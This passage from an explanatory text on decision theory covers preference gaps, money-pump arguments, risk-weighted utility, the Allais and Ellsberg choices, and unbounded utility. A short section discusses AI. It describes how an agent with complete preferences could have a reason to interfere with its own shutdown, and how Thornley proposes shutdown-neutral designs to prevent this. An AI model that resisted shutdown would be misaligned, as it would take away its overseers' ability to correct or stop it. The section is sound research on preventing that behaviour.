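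Still, the proof doesn't show that ignoring the tie-breaker would be irrational, and Gustafsson's argument requires only that she could ignore it without being irrational. Thornley's policy therefore shows that an agent with preference gaps isn't bound to lose, but it doesn't settle whether such an agent is fully rational.

### Offers the agent does not foresee

An agent who doesn't know which offers are coming can still face problems under Thornley's policy. Suppose the would-be lawyer gives up A for B, and the orchestra then closes. If the only jobs left are A⁻ and A⁻⁻, the policy forbids both. Or suppose she keeps A, and later learns that the musical career would have led to an offer of A⁺, the legal job at $81,000. Thornley attributes these losses to her ignorance. An agent with complete preferences can also turn down an option without knowing where it would have led.

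What she should do is less clear when she knows that an offer *may* come. Suppose a fair coin will decide whether someone who takes B can later exchange it for A⁺. She can keep A, or take B and accept A⁺ if she gets the chance. If the coin lands heads, the second plan gives her A⁺, which is better than A. If it lands tails, the plan gives her B, which is no worse than A. Some of Thornley's critics concluded that she ought to give up A.

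Their argument relies on the principle that an agent must prefer one option to another if it is better in some state and not worse in any. Thornley replied that this principle produces cyclic preferences when there are gaps. Let B⁺ be the musical career with slightly higher pay, and consider four options:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | B | B |
| Option 2 | B⁻ | A⁺ |
| Option 3 | A | A |
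| Option 4 | A⁻ | B⁺ |

Option 1 is better than option 2 on heads, and there is a gap between them on tails. Option 2 is better than option 3 on tails, and there is a gap between them on heads. So the principle ranks option 1 above option 2, and option 2 above option 3. In the same way, it ranks option 3 above option 4, and option 4 above option 1. Anyone who wants to avoid cycles must give up either the principle or the gaps. If she gives up the principle, she may keep A.

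The multi-utility representation can support the same conclusion. If one of her utility functions ranks B far below A, it also ranks a gamble with even chances of B and A⁺ below A. She then has no overall preference between keeping A and taking the gamble, though she may regret keeping A if the coin lands heads.

### A committee with vetoes

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, compared an agent with preference gaps to a committee. Each member has complete preferences and a veto, so the committee makes a swap only if every member prefers the result. This is the multi-utility representation with a committee member in place of each utility function. Wentworth's original example was a financial market, where each trader has a utility function but the market may not.

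A committee that considers each offer separately avoids the recruiter's first money pump, because some member vetoes the swap of A for B. But it also vetoes that swap when B is certain to lead to A⁺, so it misses a sure gain. Wentworth at first thought such a committee could not be exploited. Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, persuaded him otherwise, and in 2023 Wentworth and David Lorell argued that the members would gain by signing a contract that completes the committee's preferences.

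In their example, John and David form a committee to choose a pizza to share. John's utilities are 3 for pepperoni, 2 for mushroom and 1 for anchovy. David's are 3 for anchovy, 2 for pepperoni and 1 for mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either, so the committee has a preference gap between anchovy and each of the others. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

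To see how a contract could help, suppose that each evening they receive a mushroom or an anchovy pizza with equal probability, and then get at most one offer. If they have mushroom, someone offers them anchovy 40% of the time. If they have anchovy, someone always offers them pepperoni.

Without a contract, they veto every swap. If John and David both give up their vetoes, 20% of evenings move from mushroom to anchovy (0.5 × 0.4) and 50% move from anchovy to pepperoni. This leaves fewer evenings with anchovy, and David is worse off. They can fix this by letting chance decide, when they sign the contract, whether David gives up his veto. If he does so with probability 0.4, the chance of moving from anchovy to pepperoni is also 20%, so the chance of anchovy stays the same.

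| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's expected utility | David's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| John gives up his veto, David does so with probability 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

The contract in the last row moves 20 percentage points from mushroom to pepperoni, and both members prefer it to no contract. Once they have signed, a utility function can describe the committee's choices. If David gives up his veto, the committee ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. If he keeps it, we can treat anchovy and pepperoni as tied above mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell concluded that preferences with such gaps are unstable, because an agent has a reason to replace them with preferences that a utility function can represent.

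The members must agree on how likely each offer is and be able to reach and enforce a bargain. Wentworth and Lorell also acknowledged that the members in their model are strangely inconsistent, because they think about future offers when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Thornley used this inconsistency to argue that an agent that can foresee the offers doesn't need a contract, since it can take them into account as it chooses, while one that can't foresee them has no reason to sign. The argument for a contract works best when a far-sighted designer sets the preferences of an agent that will later judge each trade separately.

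The pizza example supports Thornley's reply if we replace the committee with a single agent that has the same gaps. At the start, this agent can plan to swap mushroom for anchovy whenever possible, and to swap anchovy for pepperoni with probability 0.4. Both utility functions rank this plan above refusing every offer. The agent has no preference between anchovy and either of the other toppings, so it can carry out the plan without acting against a preference. John and David need a contract because each of them could gain by breaking the plan.

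### Dynamic strong maximality

Thornley's policy leaves open how an agent should choose among plans when chance events may intervene. Sami Petersen proposed a more general rule, *dynamic strong maximality*, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). It builds on Bradley's Strong Maximality, which excludes any option that the agent considers worse than another, then any option that the agent regards as exactly as good as an excluded one, and so on. Under Petersen's rule, an agent may follow a plan if and only if:

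- Strong Maximality permits the plan among those still available; and
- no plan that was available earlier was better than it.

The second condition excludes A⁻ once the lawyer has given up A. It only narrows the set of plans her preferences already permit, so it never requires her to act against them.

Petersen calls an agent *unexploitable* if no forcing pump works against it, and *opportunistic* if it also avoids non-forcing pumps, and so never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. When there is no uncertainty, an agent that satisfies Suzumura consistency and Strong Maximality is unexploitable even if it never looks ahead. To be opportunistic, it needs the dynamic rule and some foresight.

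If a naive chooser follows dynamic strong maximality, any plan it finds acceptable at the start stays acceptable as it carries the plan out, and any continuation it later finds acceptable was part of an initially acceptable plan. It therefore never ends up with an outcome worse than another it could have reached. The result extends to decisions with chance events, provided the chooser's preferences are stable and the probability of an event does not depend on what the chooser plans to do after it.

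Gaps create a further problem for a sophisticated chooser, because backward induction requires predicting each later choice and a gap leaves that choice open. Petersen uses a procedure from Rabinowicz in which, whenever several later choices are acceptable, the agent considers a separate version of the problem for each, solves every version, and picks the best solution. This procedure does not always prevent sure losses when combined with ordinary Strong Maximality, but it does when combined with the dynamic rule, even if the probability of an event depends on what the agent will do afterwards.

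These theorems show that, in a wide range of decisions, an agent with preference gaps can avoid every foreseeable sure loss. Thornley's proof established this for simple decisions. The theorems don't answer Gustafsson's objection, because the second condition again lets options that are no longer available affect the present choice.

### Complete in all but name?

An agent whose earlier choices restrict its later ones may come to behave as if it had no preference gaps. After giving up A for B, the lawyer always refuses A⁻, just as she would if she preferred B to A⁻. Petersen calls this narrowing of the options *trammelling* and considers whether it would eventually make an agent with gaps indistinguishable from one with complete preferences.

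Petersen argues that when the agent knows which choices it may face, no narrowing occurs beyond that in its original choice of plan. Imagine a mule that cannot rank a bale of hay and a bucket of water, placed in different directions. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict it will end up there. But this does not show that the mule preferred hay at the start, or that it would choose hay again tomorrow.

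Unforeseen choices do not narrow the agent's options if they lead only to outcomes it already knew about, but new outcomes can. Suppose the lawyer believes she faces a single choice between A and B, and takes B. If the firm then unexpectedly offers her A⁻, the rule requires her to keep B, although she has no preference between B and A⁻.

Petersen proves a limit on this effect for decisions without chance events. Suppose outcomes fall into classes, and the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class but no two in different classes. Then the best outcomes in each class remain open to the agent, however many unforeseen choices arise. For example, if an agent could compare jobs only within the same profession, the best job in law would never rule out the best job in music, or the reverse.

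The theorem covers only preference gaps that no improvement can close, so this limit doesn't apply to the original career example. There, a large enough salary may lead the would-be lawyer to prefer law to music, which means we cannot sort her legal and musical options into separate classes.

An agent that follows the dynamic rule can still behave differently from any agent with complete preferences. Suppose it sometimes picks A⁺ and sometimes B from a menu of A, A⁺ and B. If it were indifferent between A⁺ and B, it would always choose B⁺ from a menu of A⁺, B and B⁺. An agent with preference gaps may instead choose A⁺, so no single complete ranking describes what it is willing to choose from both menus.

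The objection does hold for a single finished series of choices, because we can usually find a complete ranking that would have produced it. Someone who cares only about what the agent actually does may not be reassured to learn that it could have chosen otherwise. The gaps matter in practice when we want to predict what the agent would do in other situations, or whether it would pay to change its situation.

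### Predictions about artificial agents

Some writers on AI have argued that capable artificial agents will behave as if they maximise expected utility, because others could exploit them if they did not. Thornley points out that the representation theorems are not about exploitation, and that the money-pump arguments need substantive premises that such agents might not satisfy. In 2023, the philosopher Adam Bales rejected the prediction for broader reasons.

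Bales argues that immunity to money pumps may bring little benefit. A pump harms an agent only if someone knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and can make the necessary offers. Satisfying the axioms also does not protect an agent against fraud, threats or better-informed traders, and people are more often exploited in these ways. The agent could instead put the effort needed to remove every inconsistency into other abilities, such as understanding financial markets.

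A company board that decides by majority vote can have cyclic preferences. Suppose one director ranks three proposals X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Many companies let their boards decide this way despite facing strong competition, presumably because would-be exploiters rarely profit from these cycles or because voting has advantages that outweigh the risk. Bales does not regard this as decisive, and a board may differ from an artificial agent that makes thousands of trades a day.

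Bales also argues that the prediction would tell us little even if it were true. Redescribing the outcomes can remove any apparent cycle, as in the coffee drinker's case, so any behaviour maximises expected utility unless we limit what the utility function may contain. He concludes that developing more capable systems may push them towards approximating expected-utility maximisation, especially where exploitation is a real risk, which is a much weaker claim than the original prediction.

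Some designers want artificial agents to have preference gaps. Thornley has proposed an agent that can rank two courses of events if its operators shut it down at the same time in both, but has a preference gap between them if the shutdown times differ. Such an agent is meant to work towards its goals without giving anything up to hasten or delay its own shutdown. An agent with complete preferences would usually favour some shutdown times over others, and so have a reason to interfere with its shutdown. The gaps alone do not ensure the intended behaviour, because an agent with no preference between two options may still pick either, so Thornley adds conditions on how the agent chooses under uncertainty.

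Avoiding missed gains could undermine this design. An agent that foresees a path from A through B to A⁺ has a reason to give up A, despite the preference gap between A and B. If the agent keeps running in A and A⁺ but is shut down in B, it may have a reason to interfere with the shutdown button on the way to A⁺. Petersen's rule also permits the agent to stop at B, but not to stay at A.

Thornley has acknowledged another difficulty. An agent that prefers A to B has a reason to protect that preference, since losing it could lead the agent to choose B. An agent with a gap between A and B has no such reason to protect the gap, because a new preference for either one would not lead it to choose anything it now considers worse. As one remedy, he has considered training the agent to value keeping its present pattern of preferences, including the gaps.

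## Preferences that break independence or continuity

An agent can rank every pair of options without ranking them by expected utility. Some agents violate independence, because the value they place on a chance of a prize depends on what else the lottery might yield. Others violate continuity, because they will not accept even the smallest chance of some outcomes, such as death, in exchange for any amount of a lesser good.

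### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published two choices that many people make in a way that violates expected utility theory. The outcomes depend on which of 100 numbered tickets is drawn. People first choose between A and B, and then between C and D.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| B | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| C | $0 | $5M | $0 |
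| D | $1M | $1M | $0 |

Option A pays $1 million for certain. Option B offers a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Option C offers a 10% chance of $5 million, and option D an 11% chance of $1 million. Many people prefer A to B and C to D. They don't want to risk a certain $1 million, but if they will probably get nothing anyway, they will accept a chance of winning that is one percentage point lower for a much larger prize.

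For an agent that maximises expected utility, preferring A to B means that

u($1M) > 0.01 · u($0) + 0.89 · u($1M) + 0.10 · u($5M),

and subtracting 0.89 · u($1M) from both sides gives

0.11 · u($1M) > 0.01 · u($0) + 0.10 · u($5M).

Preferring C to D means that

0.90 · u($0) + 0.10 · u($5M) > 0.89 · u($0) + 0.11 · u($1M),

and subtracting 0.89 · u($0) from both sides gives

0.01 · u($0) + 0.10 · u($5M) > 0.11 · u($1M).

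The two results contradict each other, so no utility function over money fits both preferences. Outside the last column of the table, which covers tickets 12–100, A is identical to D and B is identical to C. On tickets 12–100, A and B pay the same as each other, and so do C and D. By the sure-thing principle, those tickets should therefore not affect either choice, so anyone who prefers A to B must also prefer D to C.

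Many people stand by Allais's choices on reflection, so the pattern is not just a slip. In two 1968 experiments described in Lara Buchak's *Replies to Commentators* (2017), Kenneth MacCrimmon asked people to make the choices and then to pick the more logical of two prepared arguments about them. In one experiment, 40% made Allais's choices, but 80% picked the argument for them. In the other, about 40% made the choices and 50% picked the argument for them. Buchak adds that people tend to keep these preferences after hearing the case against them, whereas they tend to give up intransitive ones. This doesn't make the preferences rational, but it suggests that they reflect something people care about.

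### Weighting each step up in utility

Buchak's *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (2017) describes a worker who can take a dull, stable job with a utility of 4 or join a start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of failing (utility 1), a 50% chance of moderate success (4), a 29% chance of great success (6) and a 1% chance of amazing success (7). Its expected utility is 4.01, so an expected-utility maximiser joins it.

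We can reach the same figure by adding up steps. The worker is sure of at least 1, has an 80% chance of at least 3 more, a 30% chance of a further 2, and a 1% chance of a further 1:

1 + 0.8 · 3 + 0.3 · 2 + 0.01 · 1 = 4.01.

*Rank-dependent utility*, which the economist John Quiggin introduced in 1982, adjusts the probabilities in this sum. If x₁ is the worst outcome and xₙ the best, the value of a gamble is

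u(x₁) + Σᵢ₌₂ⁿ r(Pᵢ) · (u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)),

where Pᵢ is the probability of doing at least as well as xᵢ, and r is a function that rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, this is expected utility. If r(p) = p², the start-up is worth only 3.10 and the worker takes the stable job. If r(p) = √p, it is worth 4.88.

Buchak defends this formula in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), calling it *risk-weighted expected utility*. The formula is the same as Quiggin's, but Quiggin meant it to describe how people choose, while Buchak uses it to say how they may rationally choose (Easwaran 2026, *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*). For Buchak, r expresses how much the agent cares about what happens in the worse states compared with the better ones. An agent can therefore value every extra dollar equally and still avoid risk. With r(p) = p², such an agent would turn down a coin flip to win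 $299 or lose $100.

It matters that r applies to the probability of doing *at least* as well as a given outcome. If we squared the probability of each outcome separately, a coin flip between utilities of 100 and 101 would be worth ¼ · 100 + ¼ · 101 = 50.25. The agent would then prefer 100 for sure, although the flip cannot turn out worse. The rank-dependent formula gives the flip a value of 100 + ¼ · 1 = 100.25.

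To apply the formula to Allais's choices, let u($0) = 0, u($1M) = 1, u($5M) = 2 and r(p) = p².

| | Expected utility | Risk-weighted expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1.09 | 0.99² · 1 + 0.10² · 1 = 0.9901 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.10² · 1 + 0.10² · 1 = 0.02 |
| D | 0.11 | 0.11² · 1 = 0.0121 |

The agent now prefers A to B and C to D. Choosing B over A, or C over D, adds a 10% chance of getting $5 million instead of $1 million, which raises the value by 0.01 in both cases. It also reduces the chance of getting at least $1 million by one percentage point. This reduction lowers the value by 0.0199 when the chance falls from 100% to 99%, but by only 0.0021 when it falls from 11% to 10%.

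Buchak proves a representation theorem for this rule. Preferences that satisfy its axioms, which are strictly weaker than those for expected utility, determine a single probability function, a single function r, and a utility function unique up to scale and zero point. The dispute with expected utility theory is therefore about which axioms a rational agent must obey.

### When the sure thing is itself a gamble

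The value a risk-weighted agent assigns to a gamble can depend on how the agent describes it. Suppose a gamble offers equal chances of utilities 0, 1 and 2. With r(p) = p², it is worth 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9. Now suppose the agent treats the two worse outcomes as a single outcome worth ¼, the value that an even chance of 0 or 1 would have alone. The gamble is then worth ¼ + 1/9 · 7/4 = 4/9. Its expected utility is 1 under either description.

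The agent must therefore describe outcomes in full, as in Savage's grand world. But $1 million is not a sure thing there, because its owner may still fall ill or lose the money. In *Risk writ large*, Thoma and Weisberg (2017) replaced each prize in Allais's choices with a bell curve centred on its utility, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Using the same r, they found that A was worth about 0.887 and B 0.900, while C was still better than D, so the risk-weighted agent made the same choices as an expected-utility maximiser.

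Making the agent more cautious by raising x in r(p) = pˣ did not help, because D overtook C before A overtook B. The Allais pattern returned when they cut the standard deviation to 0.1 and set x anywhere from 2.05 to almost 2.9. But the agent would then have to be almost certain that life with the million will go better than it had expected life without the money to go.

Buchak offers two replies. The first is that the curves should be skewed, because a million dollars makes the worst outcomes much less likely without ruling them out. With skewed curves and a utility of 1.3 instead of 2 for $5 million, r(p) = p² produces the Allais pattern at spreads of up to about 0.17. The second is that people take the thought experiment at face value and treat the money as a stand-in for something valuable in itself. Some people make the same choices when the prizes are states of health. The second reply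 preserves the Allais choices as evidence that attitudes to risk matter, but it doesn't make the rule easier to use, because in real decisions the agent still has to describe everything that might happen after it gets the money.

### Redescribing the outcomes

A defender of expected utility can accept Allais's choices by arguing that $0 in B is a different outcome from $0 in C. Someone who chooses B and draws ticket 1 has given up a guaranteed million, and will probably regret it.

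Suppose this regret lowers the utility of $0 in B to −x. With the utilities above, B is then worth 1.09 − 0.01x, so the agent prefers A if x is more than 9, meaning the regret is over nine times as bad as the first million is good. If u($5M) is 1.2, the regret only has to be slightly worse than the first million is good. The agent still prefers C to D, by 0.12 to 0.11.

Regret doesn't explain every case. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes someone near death who makes Allais's choices on behalf of their children. The draw will take place after the person dies, and the children will never learn of it, so nobody will feel regret. The person may still prefer A to B and C to D. To fit these preferences, the description of the outcome has to include that the person ran an avoidable risk.

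The economist Mark Machina devised a similar case about fairness. A mother has one treat, which she can give to her daughter Abbie or her son Ben, and she would rather toss a coin than give it to either of them outright. Under expected utility theory, a lottery cannot rank above both of its prizes. But the theory allows "Abbie gets the treat after a fair toss" and "Abbie gets the treat without a toss" to count as different outcomes.

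Redescribing outcomes without limit would make any behaviour fit the theory, as it did with cyclic preferences. Schwarz replies that the theory still makes predictions when we have independent evidence about someone's beliefs and desires. For example, we can safely assume that players at a world chess championship want to win and can see the board.

A more serious problem with redescription is that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires a ranking of every lottery between outcomes. No lottery can have "Abbie gets the treat without a toss" as a prize if winning it by lottery counts as a toss. The mother can hardly have preferences about impossible lotteries, so we can no longer expect her to satisfy the axioms for all lotteries. Redescription therefore protects the advice to maximise expected utility but weakens one of the main arguments for it.

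### Planning one thing and preferring another

Allais's preferences can also cause trouble when an agent makes its choice in stages. Suppose it knows it will face the following:

1. A draw gives it $1 million with probability 0.89, which ends the matter.
2. Otherwise, it chooses between $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million.

Before the draw, planning to take the million amounts to choosing A, and planning to gamble amounts to choosing B, because 0.11 · 10/11 = 0.10. The risk-weighted agent prefers the first plan, by 1 to 0.9901. But if it reaches the choice, it prefers to gamble, because the million is still worth 1 and the gamble is now worth (10/11)² · 2, or about 1.65. An expected-utility maximiser never reverses its preference in this way, because the 0.89 chance of a million adds the same amount to both plans.

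Now suppose that, before the draw, a dealer offers to replace the whole arrangement with $1 million less a small fee. A sophisticated agent predicts that it would gamble if it reached the choice, so refusing the dealer amounts to choosing B. It prefers the million less the fee to B, so it accepts the offer, even though it could have had the full million by refusing the dealer and then declining to gamble. This is the money pump for independence in *Money-Pump Arguments*, and it is forcing for an agent that reasons backwards and considers only the outcomes it can still reach.

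An agent with Allais's preferences could avoid this pump by preferring the million to the gamble at the second stage. It would then have the opposite problem if the draw paid nothing with probability 0.89, because it would plan to gamble (C) and later prefer the million (D). Gustafsson has another pump that works in either case. A coin toss gives the agent D on heads and B on tails. It can then pay a fee to swap D for C, or B for A, and it will accept either offer. Before the toss, however, it has a 45% chance of nothing, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 5% chance of $5 million with or without the swaps, fees aside. It would therefore pay a smaller fee in advance to avoid both offers, although it could have refused them when they came. Gustafsson uses the same pump against the choices devised by Daniel Ellsberg, in which people avoid bets with unknown chances.

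The economist Peter Hammond reached a more general conclusion in 1988 without involving a dealer. He assumed that only consequences matter to choice. An agent should therefore treat the remaining part of a decision tree as if it were the whole tree, and should select the same consequences from any two trees that offer the same ones. Hammond showed that an agent that behaves this way in every finite tree has complete and transitive preferences that satisfy independence. If its behaviour is also continuous, it maximises expected utility. The proof relies on ignoring the branches that did not occur, so it is less likely to persuade someone who rejects independence and already thinks those branches can matter.

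### Risks already run and plans already made

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, replies that a risk can still matter after it has passed. An agent that reaches the second stage has already faced an 89% chance of winning the million at the draw. It should evaluate its remaining options as parts of the original lottery, so it still compares A with B and takes the million. If the draw had offered an 89% chance of nothing, it would compare C with D and gamble.

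The mother's choice makes it plausible that a past risk can matter to a later decision. Suppose she tosses the coin and Abbie wins. Ben could say that his mother prefers a toss to giving Abbie the treat, so she should toss again. She can answer that he has already had his chance. It is harder to see why a past risk should influence someone who cares only about money and risk. Machina's agent also needs to know how far back to look. If every past risk affects how it should treat the next one, it may have to review its whole life before placing a bet.

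Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in a 1990 book. A resolute agent plans to take the million and does so, although it would gamble if it faced the same choice without a plan. It gets the full million, while a sophisticated agent with the same preferences pays the fee. Gustafsson objects that it is unclear what resolve consists in. If adopting the plan changes the agent's preferences, the agent avoids the fee only by giving up the preferences that the argument was meant to criticise. If adopting the plan makes the agent unable to gamble later, the agent has an option that was not in the original decision tree, and we can make that option too expensive to use. Otherwise, the agent acts against its present preference, and the dispute is the same as the one over the resolute coffee drinker.

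Sometimes the agent needs only foresight. The philosopher James Joyce described a risk-weighted agent that values money linearly and has r(p) = p². One bookmaker offers it a bet that costs 10 cents and pays $1 if an event with probability 0.3 occurs. Another offers to buy the same bet from it for 50 cents. If the agent considers each offer separately, it refuses both, because it values the bet at only 9 cents and would want at least 51 cents to take the other side. It therefore misses a certain gain of 40 cents. Buchak answers that an agent that knows about both offers will compare plans and find that buying the bet and then selling it is best. Once the agent has bought the bet, it still prefers to sell. In Allais's case foresight is not enough, because the agent later wants to abandon its plan.

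In 2001 the economists Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden formally defined immunity to money pumps and added a demand that the agent take full advantage of favourable opportunities. They showed that behaviour can meet both requirements while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions. To derive a complete ranking that obeys the sure-thing principle, they had to add two further conditions. An agent can choose its plan by some eccentric rule and still be immune to pumping, as long as it avoids any plan that another is sure to beat and then keeps to its choice. So avoiding sure losses doesn't show that an agent maximises expected utility, and the case for independence also needs a premise about how past events may affect present choices.

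### Lexical priorities

Gustafsson illustrates a failure of continuity with someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would not accept any risk of death to get the second bar. Continuity requires one bar to be exactly as good as some gamble between two bars and death. No such gamble exists, because a gamble with no chance of death is just two bars, which she prefers to one, and she prefers one bar to a gamble with any higher chance of death.

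Her preferences are *lexical*, meaning that she ranks options by one good and considers another only to break ties, much as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters match. In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that such preferences can satisfy all the other axioms, and that an ordered list of utilities can represent them. We can give death the list (0, 0), one bar (1, 1) and two bars (1, 2). A gamble with a chance q of death and otherwise two bars then has the expected utilities (1 − q, 2 − 2q). If q is above zero, the first entry is below 1, so she prefers one bar for sure, whatever the second entries are. She has no preference gaps, unlike an agent who prefers one option to another only if all her utility functions agree.

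But the second entry will rarely matter, because few real options carry exactly the same risk of death. Even crossing the road to buy candy involves some risk, so this agent would stay at home if that were safer. The agent could ignore risks below some threshold, but many small risks can add up to a large one.

Gustafsson's argument against lexical preferences comes close to a money pump but isn't quite one. Suppose an agent who puts avoiding death above everything else holds a gamble that will almost certainly give her two candy bars, but might kill her. She would pay a dollar to remove the risk, whether it was one in a thousand or one in a trillion, so a dealer can collect the dollar for something that is almost certain to make no difference. A lexical optimist, who puts some wonderful outcome above everything else, would likewise pay a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small chance of it.

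Unlike the victim of a true money pump, this agent gets a lower risk of death for her dollar, which is a good trade by her own ranking. Gustafsson therefore needs a further principle that forbids paying a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small chance of a benefit. He finds this principle compelling, but concedes that it may be less plausible than the rule against sure losses. The principle seems unlikely to convince anyone who doubts continuity, because it forbids the trades that lexical preferences favour.

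An agent can also give priority to the worst outcome of a gamble, whatever that outcome is. Under the usual version of this rule, *maximin*, only the worst outcome matters, so the agent is indifferent between $1 for sure and an even chance of $1 or $1 million. Easwaran avoids this result by letting the weights in the risk-weighted formula become infinite. The worst outcome then takes priority, but the agent still prefers the gamble, because it can't pay less than $1 and may pay more.

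### Unbounded utility

An agent can obey continuity and still stake a great deal on tiny chances. If its utility function has no upper limit, then for any sure outcome and any positive probability, however small, some prize is good enough that the agent would give up the sure outcome for that probability of winning it.

This also brings back the problem of Bernoulli's coin-tossing game, which is often called the St Petersburg gamble. An agent with square-root utility values the original game at only a few dollars. But suppose the prizes are $4, $16, $64 and so on, multiplying by four with each toss. Their utilities are 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the game's expected utility is

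½ · 2 + ¼ · 4 + ⅛ · 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite. We can build such a game for any agent whose utility has no upper limit.

The infinite total causes several problems:

- Adding a dollar to every prize makes the game better however the coin falls, but its expected utility is still infinite, so the formula cannot register the improvement.
- A one-in-a-million chance of playing the game also has infinite expected utility, so the agent would give up any ordinary prize for it.
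- Every prize the agent could win has finite utility. Whatever it wins, it would therefore rather give the prize back and play again, even for a fee.

Other games have no expected utility. Suppose we toss a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first head comes on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ/n units of utility when n is odd and loses that amount when n is even. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the terms 1, −½, ⅓, −¼ and so on, and their total depends on the order in which we add them.

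The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not apply to these games because it covers only lotteries with finitely many outcomes, and Gustafsson limits his defence of the axioms in the same way. Easwaran, developing a proposal by Mark Colyvan, compares two gambles directly without first giving each a value. By this method, the game with the extra dollar is better because it pays more in every state. But the method does not determine how much to pay for either game.

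If utility has an upper and a lower limit, every expected utility is finite, but an agent close to the upper limit is nearly indifferent to further improvement. Suppose that utility runs from 0 to 1 and that the agent's present situation has a utility of 0.999. The agent would refuse a gamble with a 0.2% chance of an outcome at the bottom of the scale, however good the alternative. Near the lower limit, it becomes reckless. From a utility of 0.001, it would accept a 99.8% chance of any disaster for a 0.2% chance of an outcome at the top. A bounded function also cannot represent an agent that values every additional life saved equally, if there is no limit to how many it might save.

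The foundations of expected utility theory do not settle whether utility should be bounded. Savage's axioms imply that it is bounded when they cover acts with infinitely many outcomes. Schwarz notes that in Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, preferences determine a unique representation only if utility is unbounded.

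## Belief without a single prior

In Allais's choices, the numbered tickets fix the probability of every outcome. When nothing fixes the probabilities this way, an agent may be unable to settle on one probability function, even if it knows exactly what it wants.

### Why an agent might have no prior

A person's evidence may be too thin to favour one probability over all others. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a nuclear war before 2100. Most people could rule out some probabilities as too high or too low, but nothing they know favours 0.31832 over 0.20993. John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that some probabilities cannot be ranked at all. He thought that when we set out for a walk, rain is sometimes neither more likely, less likely, nor exactly as likely as no rain. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, call his account the earliest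 formal theory of beliefs that numerical probabilities cannot represent.

One remedy is to give equal probability to any possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish. Keynes objected that the probabilities then depend on how we divide up the possibilities. Someone who knows nothing about European populations might judge that a man is as likely to live in Great Britain as in France. By the same reasoning, he is as likely to live in England as in France. Together, these judgements imply that there is zero probability that he lives in Scotland or Wales.

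The same problem arises with quantities. Suppose we know only that a one-pound weight has a volume between 1 and 3 cubic inches. If equal ranges of volume are equally likely, there is a one-in-four chance that the volume is below 1.5. But this volume range implies a density between ⅓ and 1 pound per cubic inch. If equal ranges of density are equally likely, there is an even chance that the density is above ⅔, which means the volume is below 1.5.

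An agent that must divide probability among rival theories faces this problem too. It could assign two theories a probability of one half each. If one of them has three versions, the agent could instead assign a quarter to each version and a quarter to the other theory, which would raise the total for the theory with three versions to three quarters.

The agent may also be sure that none of its theories is true. To calculate expected utility using three simplified models of inflation, an economist must give them probabilities that add up to 1, although she thinks all three are false. She could reserve some probability for "something else", but that hypothesis doesn't predict what any policy would do, so she cannot use it in the calculation.

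### Do choices reveal a prior anyway?

Bayesians can reply that an agent has a prior even if it can't state one, because its choices reveal the prior. In 1926, Frank Ramsey showed how to work it out from those choices. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a sure outcome with utility 30 and a bet with utility 100 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Its probability for rain is then 0.3. More generally, if the sure outcome has utility y and the bet has utility x if it rains and z otherwise, the agent's probability for rain is (y − z)/(x − z).

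Frank Knight thought that people act on an estimated probability when they have no objective one, although his distinction between risk and uncertainty is often taken to support the opposite view.

Ramsey's method assumes that the agent has complete preferences, so that some sure outcome is exactly as good as the bet. An agent whose probabilities for rain range from 0.2 to 0.5 might prefer the bet to any sure utility below 20, prefer any sure utility above 50 to the bet, and have no preference in between. Forcing the agent to choose would not give it a preference, just as it did not give the would-be lawyer one. If the agent switches from the bet to the sure outcome at 30 but could just as easily have switched at 45, neither 0.3 nor 0.45 is its probability for rain.

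The method also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, which ensures that the probability we infer does not depend on the stakes. Savage did not need this assumption, but he did need the sure-thing principle. Daniel Ellsberg devised choices in which people seem to have clear preferences but still reveal no prior.

### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg's 1961 article describes an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and the agent can bet on its colour for a prize of $100. The last two columns give the lowest and highest average winnings across all possible proportions of black and yellow balls.

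| Bet | Red ball | Black ball | Yellow ball | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 | $0 | $66.67 |
| Red-or-yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | $33.33 | $100 |
| Black-or-yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | $66.67 | $66.67 |

People typically prefer Red to Black, and Black-or-yellow to Red-or-yellow. In both cases they choose the bet with a known chance of winning.

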